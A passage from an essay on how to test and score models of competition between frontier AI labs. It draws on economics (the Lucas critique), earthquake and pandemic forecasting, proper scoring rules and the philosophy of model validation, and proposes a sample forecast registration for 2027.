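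Goals and constraints can also change. If another government sees the restriction as a threat and doubles the follower's budget, catch-up takes about nine months, less than before the restriction. Economists have found similar instability in models meant to avoid it. In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (2007), Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez allowed supposedly fixed parameters of a model of the US economy to vary, and found strong evidence that they did. According to Hurtado, an economist at Spain's central bank, a standard modern model would have shifted in the 1970s much as an old Phillips curve did.

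Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, discusses a further objection, that Lucas's critique also applies to his own remedy. The remedy treats policy as something an economist can vary at will, but real officials choose policies for reasons. Grossman therefore proposes modeling policymakers' choices too. Race models may need this extension because a government might tighten export controls in response to a follower catching up. An analyst who ignored that could conclude that export controls speed followers up.

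### How much the critique matters in practice

Economists rarely dispute Lucas's logic, but they disagree about the size of the shifts. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), a quantitative review of the literature, finds no evidence left for his critique after discounting models with questionable specifications.

*Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch, 2002) simulates economies in which people look ahead and the central bank changes its policy halfway through, by about as much as the US Federal Reserve did. Rudebusch fitted a simple model without expectations to 5,000 simulated histories for each combination of economy and policy change, then ran a standard test for a break. When nothing has changed, the test still finds a break about 5% of the time. When policy had changed, it typically found one in 6% of histories, and in no more than 16% for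 any combination.

A weak test could explain this result, but the fitted coefficients also moved very little. The test detected more of the shifts when Rudebusch roughly doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, but it still missed at least half.

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, put more of the blame on the test. The test assumes that unexplained variation is equally large before and after the change, but a policy that stabilizes the economy reduces that variation. In their simulations, the usual test detected a true shift in the equations for output and inflation at most 10% of the time. Allowing for the change in variation made detection about five times as likely. They conclude that the critique did matter for the change in US monetary policy in the early 1980s. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, had already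 found that another common test can't detect the problem in small samples.

Models with explicit goals don't always do better. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, found that some were less stable than simple models fitted to past behavior. If a modeler misjudges what people want or how they form expectations, parameters that were supposed to be fundamental will also shift when the rules change. It would be sensible to test a simple race model alongside one with explicit goals.

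This evidence gives some support to using a simple model for small changes in familiar policies, but much less to using one for AI policy. Rudebusch warns that a model that was stable under past policies may not suit a policy outside historical experience. Governments have little experience of withdrawing a leading AI model or slowing all frontier AI development.

### Checking which parameters survived

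One check is to fit a model to data from before an event, run it forward, and see whether its errors grow. Estrella and Fuhrer did this with a rule describing how the Federal Reserve sets interest rates. They fitted it to data up to the third quarter of 1979, just before the Fed changed how it operated. The typical error rose from 0.77 percentage points before that date to 1.85 after it.

Formal tests gave less clear results. With a simplified version of the rule, one of two tests found a break at that date at the usual 5% level and the other did not. When the date was treated as unknown, neither test found a break. Estrella and Fuhrer accepted the break anyway because they knew from other evidence that policy had changed. AI analysts should likewise list the dates of possible breaks from public records before looking at the data.

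Searching for an unknown break date also limits which dates can be tested. Estrella and Fuhrer had to exclude the first and last 25% of their observations as possible break dates. With about four years of data on frontier competition, the same exclusion would rule out the most recent year, which includes all the events from June to November 2026.

A second check is to re-estimate the parameters separately on data from before and after an event, which requires enough data from afterward. If δ fell to a third while the leader kept gaining 1 point a month, the gap in the example would grow from 6 points to 7.5 after three months and 8.8 after six. Given the uncertainty in capability scores, an analyst would probably need at least half a year to notice. But METR's finding and the chip rule came only two weeks apart, so re-estimation might show only their combined effect.

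Modelers can also list in advance which parameters they expect to survive each kind of change. The judgments below are illustrative.

| Parameter | Leader restricts access | AI speeds up research | Labs expect rivals to slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rate, δ | Falls | May change | Survives |
| Follower's own research | May rise in response | Probably rises | May fall |
| Progress from a given amount of research compute | Survives | Rises | Survives |
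| Enmity, e | May rise | Survives | May fall |
| Hazard at a given level of capability and safety knowledge | Survives | May change | Survives |

The entries marked "survives" are the most useful for testing a model. If the progress made with a given amount of research compute changes after an access restriction, the model has failed where its author expected it to hold. A change in δ would only confirm that the analyst needs to re-estimate it.

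### When labs read the model

A published model can itself change behavior. Rudebusch describes the economist Thomas Sargent's argument about central bankers who estimate how persistent inflation is and set policy accordingly. Their policy changes the persistence, so they estimate it again and change policy again. In Rudebusch's simulations the effect was modest. The measure of persistence, which is close to 1 when inflation is very persistent, varied by at most 0.18 between policies.

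AI labs may respond more strongly, because there are only a few of them and they follow arguments about their own race. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance that labs keep racing next year is 20% plus 0.6 times the published forecast. Publishing a forecast of 80% would make the actual chance 68%, and publishing 68% instead would make it about 61%. Only a forecast of 50% would match the actual chance, since 20% + 0.6 × 50% = 50%. A forecaster who knew how labs respond could solve for this value, but in practice the 0.6 would be a guess. If labs respond sharply around some threshold, several different forecasts may each match the chance that results from publishing them.

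Estimates of catch-up time have a related problem. If a leader announces a pause because a model estimates that the follower needs 12 months to catch up, the follower learns how much time the leader is counting on and has a reason to secretly prepare to catch up faster.

A forecast can also look wrong because people heeded it. If a model gives a 75% chance of catastrophe and labs slow down because of it, the absence of a catastrophe doesn't refute the model. But defenders of any failed forecast could claim that people had heeded it. To prevent this, the modeler can publish separate forecasts for labs that keep their present pace and labs that slow down, and define in advance what would count as slowing down.

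## Registering forecasts in advance and scoring them

To register a forecast, a modeler publishes it with its scoring rule before anyone knows the outcome. This prevents knowledge of the outcome from influencing the model, as it can in a backtest. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call this approach the gold standard for evaluating a forecaster. Its main drawback is that results may take months or years to arrive.

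No AI race model appears to have a record of registered forecasts yet. Seismologists, who also model rare disasters, have been building such records since 2006. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) describes their first experiment, in which modelers used only data from before 2006 to forecast California's earthquakes from 2006 to 2011. The experiment grew into the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an independent body that supplies the data, keeps an inventory of models and publishes the standards for judging them.

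Seismologists test models without waiting for a great earthquake. In Italy they score forecasts of every earthquake of magnitude 4 or more, most of which do little damage. Race modelers would also have to rely on less severe events, though they have no past catastrophe to compare those events with.

### A procedure for race models

1. Run the model and turn its results into events with a deadline and a threshold.
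2. Archive the code, parameters and input data where the modeler can't change them.
3. Name who will decide what happened, and from which source.
4. Choose a scoring rule.
5. Add a baseline forecast and the forecasts of at least one rival model.
6. Publish every result, including the failures, beside the original wording.

A simulation can supply the probabilities. If the modeler draws the uncertain parameters from their ranges 1,000 times and trailing labs cut their testing in 700 of the runs, the forecast is a 70% chance that trailing labs will cut their testing. The event still needs a precise definition. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but calls for a more precise one, with intermediate predictions that people could check sooner.

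Archiving forecasts without the software that produces them is enough only if the forecasts never change. In 2009, modelers submitted eighteen five-year earthquake forecasts for Italy to a testing center in Zurich. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) explains that models whose forecasts depend on recent events are harder to test on past data, because the center would need to install and run the software itself. A testing center would also need to install and run any race model that responds to each new release. Otherwise, the model's author could adjust the code while appearing only to update the data.

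The source used to decide an outcome can also disappear. In a 2025 survey, the website AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category that April, so the question had no answer. Another question used a benchmark whose developers kept changing its tasks. For questions without a reliable source, *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council", a group that would judge the outcome. A race modeler will probably need one for most questions about caution.

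### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Lower scores are better for both.

Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a modeler believes an event has a 70% chance. Reporting 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while exaggerating to 90% gives a worse 0.25. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

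Now suppose Model A gives an event a 70% chance and Model B gives it 40%.

| Outcome | Brier, A | Brier, B | Logarithmic, A | Logarithmic, B | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It happens | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 1.75 to 1 for A |
| It doesn't | 0.49 | 0.16 | 1.20 | 0.51 | 2 to 1 for B |

The likelihood ratio is the probability one model gave to the outcome divided by the other's. If the event happens, the ratio is 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, so an analyst who had found the models equally credible should now give A a 64% chance of being the better one. The logarithmic scores carry the same information, because their difference, 0.56, is the natural logarithm of 1.75.

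The Brier and logarithmic scores can rank models differently. Suppose one model gives each of ten events a 99% chance, another gives each 80%, and nine of the ten happen. The first model has the better average Brier score, 0.098 against 0.100, but a worse logarithmic score, 0.47 against 0.36, because the logarithmic rule penalizes near-certain forecasts much more heavily when they are wrong. Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, compared five models of Italian earthquakes and found that two valid scores gave different winners. A modeler who chose the rule after seeing the results could therefore choose the one that favored a preferred model.

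A score also means little by itself, as *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* points out. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question gets a Brier score of 0.25 without knowing anything. A race model has to beat that score, and preferably also the score of a forecast based on how often similar events have happened before.

### How much five outcomes can show

If five independent events of this kind all happen, the likelihood ratio is 1.75⁵, or about 16 to 1 in favor of Model A. An analyst who initially considered the two models equally likely would now be 94% confident in A.

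That is the best possible result for A, but even if A's probabilities are exactly right, all five events will happen only 17% of the time. If four of the five happen, the ratio is 4.7 to 1, and if three happen, it is only 1.3 to 1.

Correlation weakens the evidence further. Suppose a single cause, such as a new law, might make all five events happen or fail together, and that they are otherwise independent. The chance of a common cause then equals the correlation between any two events. If the correlation is 0.1, the probability that all five happen is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7⁵ = 22% under Model A and 4.9% under Model B.

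| Correlation between events | Likelihood ratio if all five happen | Confidence in A, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.4 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 82% |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 1 | 1.75 | 64% |

A correlation of only 0.1 removes most of the evidence, because under Model B five successes could then come from one unlikely event instead of five. Other kinds of dependence would give different figures. Modelers can avoid guessing the dependence by registering a probability for every combination of outcomes, based on how often each combination occurs in the same simulation runs.

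Correlation between questions also rewards forecasters who gamble. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who, in 2023, considers the next American presidential election a coin toss. By picking a winner and basing every other forecast on that guess, the forecaster has a 50% chance of an excellent score on all the questions that depend on the election. Honest forecasts have a better expected score, but the gamble has a better chance of coming first. In a tournament with many race models, the winner might be the one whose author gambled on an international agreement.

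Even without correlation, small differences in skill take many questions to detect. Metaculus' *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* simulates contests between a perfect forecaster, who knows every true probability, and others whose forecasts contain random errors. With 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. In a 50-question contest, the worst forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time.

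Race modelers should register questions on which their models strongly disagree, because it takes fewer outcomes to tell those models apart. If Model A is right and gives each event a 70% chance while Model B gives 40%, it should typically take about 16 independent outcomes to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of Model A. If the models gave 55% and 45%, it would take about 150. *Comparing sequential forecasters* provides a method for comparing two forecasters as results arrive, so analysts needn't wait for the last outcome.

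### Forecasts that depend on a condition

Many of the most useful race forecasts are conditional. A government considering an agreement, for example, wants to know what labs would do with one and without one. *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), from the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes a format in which forecasters answer both questions and are scored only on the one whose condition comes true.

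Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that labs will slow down if governments sign an agreement by June, and 20% if they don't. If June passes without an agreement, evaluators can score the 20% forecast but not the 60% one, because they can't observe how labs would have behaved under an agreement. To score the 60% forecast, they would have to guess what labs would have done, perhaps with another race model.

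The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked several teams to project what would happen in each of four scenarios, which differed in matters such as vaccination and new variants. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) judged the projections only where a scenario had stayed close to reality, which was the case for 31% of the scenario-weeks. On average, an unexpected variant invalidated the scenarios' assumptions after 22 weeks.

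Where the scenarios did hold, the typical team's 95% ranges for hospital admissions contained the true figure only 42% of the time. Combining the teams' projections raised this to 80%. Race modelers who publish narrow ranges might be just as overconfident, and scoring a few of their conditional forecasts could reveal it.

Conditions can also make a model's forecasts harder to prove wrong. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project clarified that its timelines assume AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". This makes the forecasts more useful to someone considering a slowdown, but if a milestone arrives late, defenders can now say that a government or a cautious lab delayed it. A modeler can limit this problem by defining the condition precisely, registering its probability, and including some unconditional forecasts.

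The two branches may also differ for reasons other than the condition. Governments may be more likely to sign an agreement when labs already want to slow down, in which case labs would slow down more often after an agreement even if the agreement had no effect.

### What existing records measure

Several groups have published dated predictions about AI and graded them later. Most of these predictions concern what AI can do, how much computing power it uses or how much money it earns.

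The AI Futures Project grades its *AI 2027* scenario by comparing the speed of real progress with the speed in the story. At 75% of the predicted pace, nine months of the scenario's progress takes twelve months. The group's estimate rose from about 65% in February 2026 to about 75% in August. At the August pace, AI could replace human programmers in mid-2027. These percentages measure speed, so they have no Brier score and can't be compared directly with another model's probabilities.

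Most of the group's grades that concern the race are qualitative. The scenario put American rivals too far behind and got China's lag about right. It also predicted that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which the AI Futures Project counts as a miss. It predicted that leading labs would reach a level of security that the group thinks they haven't reached. The group couldn't grade the leading Chinese company's compute budget because it had too little data. The scenario's most important racing decisions, China's theft of the leading company's model and a vote on whether to slow down, don't come until 2027.

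In AI Digest's survey, 421 forecasters predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, their median forecasts were close on most of the five benchmarks. The largest error was on cybersecurity tasks, where they expected 62% and the best score was 82%. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the forecasters' 80% ranges for revenue contained the true value. The other questions covered OpenAI's risk ratings and public concern about technology, so the survey provides no evidence about how labs respond to rivals.

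The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, makes up to ten predictions a year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. In an analysis covering the 2018 to 2024 editions, predictions about industry scored 75%, with half credit for partial hits, and predictions about geopolitics scored 38%. Only four predictions were about geopolitics, so the difference is weak evidence that racing between states is harder to predict. One early miss concerned such a race. The 2018 edition predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year, but this didn't happen until 2022.

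*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, forecast AGI by 2027 and a race between the United States and China. A comment on *How did Leopold do?* (2026) describes a scorecard that another writer compiled two years after the essay. It marks three predictions as on track (AI capabilities, growth in effective compute, and capital spending), one as wrong, and two as unresolved. The prediction marked wrong, that open-source models would fade, concerns diffusion. One of the unresolved predictions, a US government project to build AGI, would be racing behavior by a state.

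| Record | Who graded it | Result | Items about the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Its authors | About 65%, then about 75% of predicted pace | Rivals' lags, China's consolidation, lab security |
| AI Digest survey | Compared with published outcomes | Close on most benchmarks, too low on revenue | None |
| State of AI Report | Its authors | 33 hits, 13 partial, 23 misses | A few on geopolitics |
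| *Situational Awareness* | An outside writer | 3 on track, 1 wrong, 2 open | Open models, a government AGI project |

An older scenario has a better record of predicting government actions. In a 2021 scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes, it did so in late 2022, more than a year earlier than he predicted.

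Lags and market shares describe competitors' positions, while export controls and government projects are their actions. None of the items above tests the central claim of most race models, that a lab takes less care when a rival gets closer. Scoring well on compute or benchmark forecasts may be a reason to trust a forecaster's account of technology, but a model without rivals could score well on them too.

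### Authors who grade themselves

The futurist Ray Kurzweil judged 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 to be correct, or 94%. Stuart Armstrong, who also co-wrote the Armstrong model, recruited volunteers to check a longer list of 172. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, one group found 42% of the predictions it checked to be true or weakly true, and another group found 30%. A later review, *Futurist predictions*, put his accuracy at 7%. These results show how much a score can depend on the grader, although the reviewers didn't all grade the same statements and many statements were vague.

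Even when the grading is honest, the score depends on how partial hits are counted. The State of AI Report publishes a reason for each verdict and advises readers to be suspicious of its partial hits. Of its ten predictions for 2025, two were hits and five were partial hits. The score is 20% if only full hits count and 45% if partial hits get half credit.

The AI Futures Project's largest error was about public attention to AI, which, on the survey measure it had chosen, grew much less than *AI 2027* predicted. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), one forecaster suggests that the group perhaps should have left this category out, because public awareness doesn't affect how fast AI improves. That is a good reason, but leaving it out would also have removed the worst result and made progress look faster. If the group had decided whether to include the category before the first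 grading, nobody would need to wonder which consideration mattered more.

### Scenarios that were never median forecasts

A detailed story is hard to score even with an independent grader. In the podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland explains that he and his co-authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. Its timing matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but his median had moved later by publication. The team still thought 2027 was among the most likely years. They knew many details were individually unlikely, and Lifland recalls giving the AI's particular goals perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

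Choosing the likeliest event at every step wouldn't have solved this, because the resulting story would include too few extraordinary events. Lifland imagines a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary. In any single month, most likely nothing extraordinary happens, but over two years there is a 52% chance of at least one such event.

Grading *AI 2027* as if it were its authors' median forecast can mislead in both directions. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best programmers was 2030, so if one arrives in 2029, the scenario will have been too early even though his median was a year too late. A race modeler who publishes a scenario should register probabilities for its main events at the same time.

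Forecasts are also hard to score when real events match them only loosely. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by forecasters who had contributed a more cautious timeline to the original project, lists many parallels between the scenario and real events. In the scenario, "AI safety sympathizers" lose influence or their jobs in 2027. FutureSearch compares this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which a judge later blocked. One grader could count that as an early success and another as a different event. FutureSearch acknowledges it can't measure how many details were right, and notes that China, which is central to the story, had been largely absent from the news.

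### Easy questions

Forecasters can improve their average score by including questions whose answers are nearly certain. Suppose a race model gets a poor Brier score of 0.36 on five questions about racing and gives 99% to twenty routine events that all happen. Its average over the 25 questions is 0.07, which looks excellent. The AI Futures Project acknowledges one prediction of this kind in *AI 2027*, calling it "an easy one" because it was already true at publication. The State of AI Report notes that predicting nothing unusual would score well without telling readers anything.

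Comparing models removes much of the problem with easy questions. If two models both give a routine event 99%, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it doesn't affect the comparison. But easy questions still take up the time of the people who write and resolve them.

The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three forecasters with strong track records to find better questions. In its *Conditional Trees*, eight such forecasters estimated how much each answer would change their view of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. To be informative, a question needs an outcome that is reasonably likely and would change that view. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting platforms. But the most informative question in the comparison scored only 6.3% of the maximum.

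### A sample registration

This example uses an invented model in which labs react to their rivals. The alternative model is the same, but with those reactions switched off.

The modeler registers the forecasts for 2027 on December 31, 2026, and archives the code and data with a university library. Three people with no ties to the labs or the modelers decide the outcomes by January 31, 2028, and publish their reasons. For capability scores, they use the values Epoch AI first publishes. The forecasts are graded with the logarithmic scoring rule.

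1. Across major releases in 2027, trailing labs give outside evaluators a shorter median testing time than leading labs do. A lab is trailing if its previous model scored below the best competing model on Epoch AI's index. The forecast is void if labs publish testing times for fewer than ten releases.
2. In the next edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, fewer than 30% of the companies submit a report. The forecast is void if no edition appears in 2027.
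3. From October to December 2027, the best closed model is on average at least 8 points ahead of the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index.
4. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind weakens a published safety commitment because of competition, or makes one depend on rivals' conduct.
5. If one of those three labs announces by August 31 that it will pause frontier training for at least 60 days, another announces a pause or slowdown within 60 days. The forecast goes unscored if no lab announces such a pause.

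| Forecast | Race model | Reactions switched off | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trailing labs test less | 70% | 45% | 50% |
| 2. Fewer companies report | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 3. Gap of at least 8 points | 65% | 45% | 50% |
| 4. Commitments weaken | 85% | 40% | 75% |
| 5. A rival follows a pause | 60% | 10% | 50% |

The baseline probability that a lab weakens a commitment is higher because OpenAI did so in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026. A common rule for short records adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 75%. Another weakened commitment would favor the race model over its rival by about 2 to 1, but over the baseline by only 1.1 to 1.

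If the first four events all happen, they favor the race model over the alternative model by about 7 to 1, assuming the events are independent. The true ratio would be lower, because greater secrecy could cause both less reporting and a wider gap. A rival's response to a pause would by itself favor the race model by 6 to 1, but the chance of such a pause is only 15% under both models, so that forecast will probably go unscored.

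## How far these checks narrow forecasts of unprecedented events

Even a race model that reproduced the known patterns, beat its baselines in a backtest and scored well on registered forecasts would have been tested only on events before the arrival of transformative AI. The forecast people care about most is about what happens during or after that arrival. Philosophers and modelers have argued for decades about whether a model's success with observed events is any reason to trust it about unobserved ones.

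### The case against validation

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that it is impossible to verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. Their examples are models of groundwater and rock chemistry, including some used to assess a proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, but they present the principles as general.

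"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" starts from the fact that natural systems are open, so a model of one can leave out something that affects the outcome. It gives the example of someone who says they will stay home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but they go out because their mother has died. Their statement was sincere but incomplete. Similarly, an AI race model could be right about rivalry and still fail because its equations leave out a war or a chip shortage.

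When a model fails, modellers often can't tell whether the main idea or a supporting assumption is wrong. A match between a model's output and the evidence can be more misleading, because different models can give the same output and two errors can cancel, as they do in the Armstrong model if an analyst halves both the lead and enmity. It would therefore be a fallacy to conclude from a match that the model is true.

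Oreskes and colleagues also note that a calibrated model usually does badly when modelers test it on data they held back, and that the modelers then adjust it again. The researchers call the result "forced empirical adequacy". They cite a review of five studies that compared models' predictions with later events. None of the models predicted the future accurately, and several had been calibrated on records too short to show the full range of possible conditions. The record of competition between frontier labs is also short, at four years.

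*Is It You or Your Model Talking?* (Hodges and Dewar, RAND, 1992) sets four conditions that a situation must meet before anyone can validate a model of it. *The Case for Repeatable Analysis with Energy Economy Optimization Models* (DeCarolis, Hunter and Sreepathi, 2020) lists these conditions and finds that long-range energy models fail the first three, partly because a 30-year projection takes 30 years to check. The table applies the same conditions to two outputs of a race model.

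| Condition | Labs' conduct over the next year | Catastrophe during the arrival of transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| People can observe and measure the situation | Partly | Not in time |
| Its causal structure stays constant over time | Roughly, within one regime | Doubtful, if AI takes over the research |
| It stays constant when conditions outside the model vary | Doubtful | Unknown |
| People can collect ample data for predictive tests | A few labs and years | None |

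Hodges and Dewar conclude that an unvalidated model gives insight only into its own assumptions. On this view, a race model's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is its author's opinion, worked out consistently and expressed as a number.

Oreskes and colleagues are sceptical of validation, but they accept that matching observations can support a model, which is a weaker claim. They add that a model gains more support from many different observations than from a few similar ones. They think models are most useful for exploring "what if" questions and challenging what people already believe.

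### Judging a model by its purpose

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, shares the worry about overconfidence but objects even to the idea of confirming a model. Modelers usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false, and users who hear that observations have confirmed the model may trust results that depend on those assumptions. Parker would instead test whether the model is adequate for a particular purpose. Under the stricter of Parker's two definitions, a model is adequate if certain users, applying it in a certain way and in certain circumstances, are very likely to achieve that purpose.

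For example, forecasters might use a model to predict whether a hurricane will push the sea above a dangerous level at particular places within 48 hours. They can test it directly by comparing its predictions with what happened in a sample of storms. Testing a model of a nuclear reactor leak that way would require a sample of leaks, which nobody wants. Scientists can instead check how well the model predicts the spread of other materials in other places, but success on flat ground only weakly supports its predictions for a reactor among hills.

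All the checks on race models are indirect tests of whether a model can forecast a catastrophe. Some of them do test other forecasts directly, as when a backtest of the capability gap tests whether a model can forecast that gap.

Climate scientists already judge models by their adequacy for a particular purpose. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), they gave less weight to some recent models, or excluded them, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables.

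If there is too little evidence that a model is adequate for a demanding purpose, Parker suggests looking for an easier purpose that is still of interest, such as showing that something is possible. A race model that can't estimate the chance of disaster might still show that a disclosure rule could backfire. But almost any consistent model can show that something is possible under its own assumptions, so doing this gives little reason to trust the model.

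Ranking policies is a more useful purpose that lies between the two. Parker describes a model for ranking water policies in the Dutch Rhine delta up to the end of the century. Its evaluators couldn't test it on future climates, so they checked whether it put past water levels in important lakes on the right side of damage thresholds, and whether experts found its response to changes in the dikes plausible. A model can get the level of risk wrong and still rank two policies correctly, as long as the error affects both equally. The expert check is weaker than the water-level check because experts can share a mistaken intuition.

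### Models as credible imagined worlds

Another defense comes from economics. Sugden (2001), in *Credible worlds*, argues that theoretical models describe imaginary worlds, and that only inductive inference can connect such a world to the real one. One of Sugden's examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people of two colors live on a checkerboard and prefer not to be heavily outnumbered by neighbors of the other color. As they move, segregated neighborhoods form even though nobody wanted segregation.

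Removing a real city's complications wouldn't turn it into a checkerboard, so the checkerboard model isn't simply a city with some factors removed. Sugden thinks we can still learn from the model, partly because its result seems to survive changes to the grid and to other convenient assumptions. A credible model's assumptions must also fit what people know about real causes, according to a passage quoted in the University of Basel's *Introduction on Modeling*.

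Race models do fairly well by this standard, since companies want to be first and testing takes time. Some results also hold in quite different models. For example, more rivals raise the risk both when developers imitate success and when firms plan ahead. But a result can be robust only to the assumptions that modelers have varied. If every model in a comparison assumes that safety work slows a lab down, their agreement is no evidence for that assumption.

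Sugden distinguishes between using a model to explain and using it to predict. Schelling's explanation of segregation needs three premises: a preference about neighbors produces segregation in the model, real people have that preference, and real cities are segregated, which anyone can check. A forecast of an AI catastrophe has only the first two kinds of premise, because nobody has observed the outcome. Race modelers can therefore use the stronger, explanatory form of argument for rushed testing or growing secrecy, but not for the catastrophe.

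### Two models that agree until the transition

Suppose two models give the same probability to everything that anyone can observe before a transition. In the mild model, labs become cautious once AI can do most AI research, and the chance of catastrophe is 5%. In the severe model, they keep racing, and the chance is 50%. An analyst who considers the models equally credible estimates a 27.5% chance of catastrophe, and evidence from before the transition cannot change that estimate.

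Even if the analyst watches a thousand releases, each has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the even odds and the 27.5% don't change. *Justifying Models*, a chapter on causal inference, makes a similar point about single-case studies, where there is little chance to learn about the model and "the beliefs we go in with are critical".

To learn anything, the analyst has to assume a link between present and later behavior. Suppose today's labs are either reckless or careful, with equal probability. Reckless labs shorten their testing in 80% of close contests and careful labs in 40%. The analyst assumes that character persists, so the severe model is right if the labs are reckless now, and the mild model is right if they are careful. If that assumption is false, the labs' present character is not evidence about the later danger.

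The analyst then observes five independent close contests, and the labs shorten their testing in all five. The probability of this is 0.8⁵, or 33%, if they are reckless and 0.4⁵, or 1%, if they are careful. The ratio is 32 to 1, so the analyst can be 97% sure that they are reckless. If q is the analyst's confidence in the link, the chance that the severe model is right is now

q × 97% + (1 − q) × 50%.

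| Confidence in the link | Severe model is right | Chance of catastrophe | Severe model is right, with unlimited evidence of recklessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 27.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 30% | 55% |
| 50% | 73% | 38% | 75% |
| 90% | 92% | 47% | 95% |
| 100% | 97% | 49% | 100% |

The last column shows that more observations of the same kind soon stop helping. An analyst with 50% confidence in the link can never exceed odds of 3 to 1 in favor of the severe model. If the labs had behaved perfectly, the odds could not have exceeded 3 to 1 the other way. So the forecast stays between 16% and 39% however long the analyst watches.

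Five contests supplied nearly all the available evidence about character, so only evidence about the link itself can now move the forecast much. The Lucas critique is a reason to start with low confidence in that link, but modelers can test similar links on smaller transitions. Hydrologists sometimes calibrate a river model on dry years and test it on wet ones, to see whether it works outside the conditions it was fitted to. A race modeler could similarly fit a model to labs' conduct from before AI began to speed up their research substantially, then test it on their later conduct. If passing that test raised the analyst's confidence in the link from 50% to 70%, the limit in the last column would rise from 75% to 85%.

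### Climate, World3 and nuclear war

Climate modelers have the best record of forecasting beyond their data. In 2020, Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten agreed with the warming that followed. Some of the others had the climate's response about right but assumed the wrong amounts of greenhouse gases and other influences. When the researchers corrected for this, 14 of the 17 agreed.

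That correction was possible because the physics linking greenhouse gases to warming doesn't depend on how much people decide to emit. Climate modelers also had smaller events to learn from. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, they correctly forecast a temporary cooling of about half a degree Celsius. A race model has no equivalent of that physics, because it is supposed to predict the human decisions that Hausfather and colleagues could correct for.

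This success is limited to a global average that changes gradually, which is easier to forecast than an abrupt change such as the collapse of an ocean current. *When All Models Are Wrong*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that predictions of specific climate futures have become more uncertain as scientists have learned more about the climate.

World3, the computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, is closer to a race model. In 2021, Gaya Herrington compared four of its scenarios with later data. The two that fitted best are a real example of the mild and severe models. Growth ends in collapse in the scenario that assumes plentiful resources, and in a much milder decline in the one that assumes rapid technological progress. About half a century of data was not enough to tell which of the two the world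 was following, because they had not yet diverged far enough.

Models of nuclear war have much better support for how smoke would cool the planet than for how likely a war is to start. Scientists can test the cooling calculations against volcanic eruptions and large wildfires, although they still dispute how much soot burning cities would produce. In 2013, Barrett and colleagues modeled one route to war, in which leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack. They used public records to help estimate how often serious false alarms occur, but relied largely on judgment for the chance that a leader would respond by launching missiles.

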